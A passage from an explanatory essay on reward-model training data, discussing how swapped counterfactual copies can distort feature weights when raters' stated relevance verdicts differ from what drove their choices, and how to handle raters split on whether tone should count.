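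Finally, 36 people judged mushrooms in three groups of 12. The group that described the important features did not take significantly longer than the group that only made choices, although groups this small can't rule out a moderate difference. The method again learned faster. These people were applying a scoring rule that the researchers had given them, so the study shows that people can pass on such a rule, but not whether they can accurately describe their own preferences.

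That matters because a rater may be influenced by a feature she calls irrelevant. Suppose each point of accuracy adds 0.8 to the log-odds of her choosing an answer and warmth adds 1, though she says that only accuracy mattered. In every pair, one answer is warm and one is a point more accurate. If the warm answer is the more accurate one half the time, she chooses the more accurate answer in 65% of pairs. The swapped copies force the model's weight on warmth to zero, and its weight on accuracy ends up at about 0.64 instead of 0.8. If the warm answer is the less accurate one in nine pairs out of ten, she chooses the more accurate answer in only 49% of pairs, and the model's weight on accuracy falls to about zero.

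The copies keep her choice but change the reason for it, so a choice she made for warmth becomes evidence against accuracy. A researcher could instead estimate both weights from the original pairs, recover the 0.8, and then drop the warmth term. Swapping is therefore safest when the ratings already follow the verdict and the researcher only needs to stop the model from learning accidental patterns.

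The method also assumes that features a rater doesn't mention are irrelevant. Peng and colleagues chose not to ask which features were irrelevant, partly because there could be so many. A relevance verdict supplies that information directly, whereas a rater who never mentions length may simply not have thought of it. If her verdict is wrong, however, the copies make the error worse by training the model on many invented examples to ignore something important. The same happens if she dismisses length when it was the only sign of completeness among the model's features.

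Swapping is easy for mushrooms, as Peng and colleagues point out, but hard for text. A researcher can exchange two source labels quickly, but she has to rewrite two answers to exchange their tone. If the rewriting also removes a caution or makes a claim sound less certain, the model will learn from the copies to ignore cautions and levels of certainty too.

### When half the raters say tone should count

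All these corrections assume that the researcher knows which verdict to apply. Suppose 50 of 100 raters say tone should count and the other 50 say it should not. Some of this disagreement may disappear when the researcher asks what they had in mind, since one group may have been thinking of condolences and the other of computer code.

If the disagreement persists, she might follow the majority. But with an even split, a few raters who answer differently on another day would decide whether the correction applies to everyone. She could also leave a disputed feature alone. Fath, Larrick and Soll did something like this with the name of an applicant's college, which they had classed as useful. A separate group of people with hiring experience rated it slightly more biasing than useful, so the researchers dropped it from their analysis. Leaving tone alone wouldn't avoid the choice in a reward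 model, because tone would then count for everyone.

A third option is to correct each rater's choices according to her own verdict. Suppose raters who accept tone as relevant choose the warm answer 73% of the time when everything else is equal. The researcher sets the other raters' rate to 50%, whatever they actually chose. The combined rate is then 62%, which gives warmth a reward of about 0.47. Under the idealised training formula described earlier, with β at 3, a system that started with equal numbers of warm and neutral answers would end up giving warm ones 80% of the time.

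The 50 raters who rejected tone said that it should make no difference, not that answers should be neutral. They have no reason to object if a warm answer beats a neutral one that is equally good in every other way, but they do if warmth makes up for a fault. For example, if each point of accuracy is worth 0.8, a warm answer could beat a neutral one that was half a point more accurate.

The researcher could therefore let warmth do little more than break ties. With a reward of 0.1, warmth could never make up for more than an eighth of a point of accuracy. This almost completely respects the verdict of raters who said tone should not count, and gives the others some of what they asked for. It wouldn't satisfy a rater who thinks a cold letter of condolence is bad however accurate it is, or one who finds warmth from a machine dishonest and wants it to count against an answer.

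Those raters want different systems. A leaderboard can accommodate them by publishing its rankings with and without the correction, as LMSYS does. A developer can let users choose the tone themselves rather than predict it for them, since information about individuals has so far done little to predict which answers they prefer.
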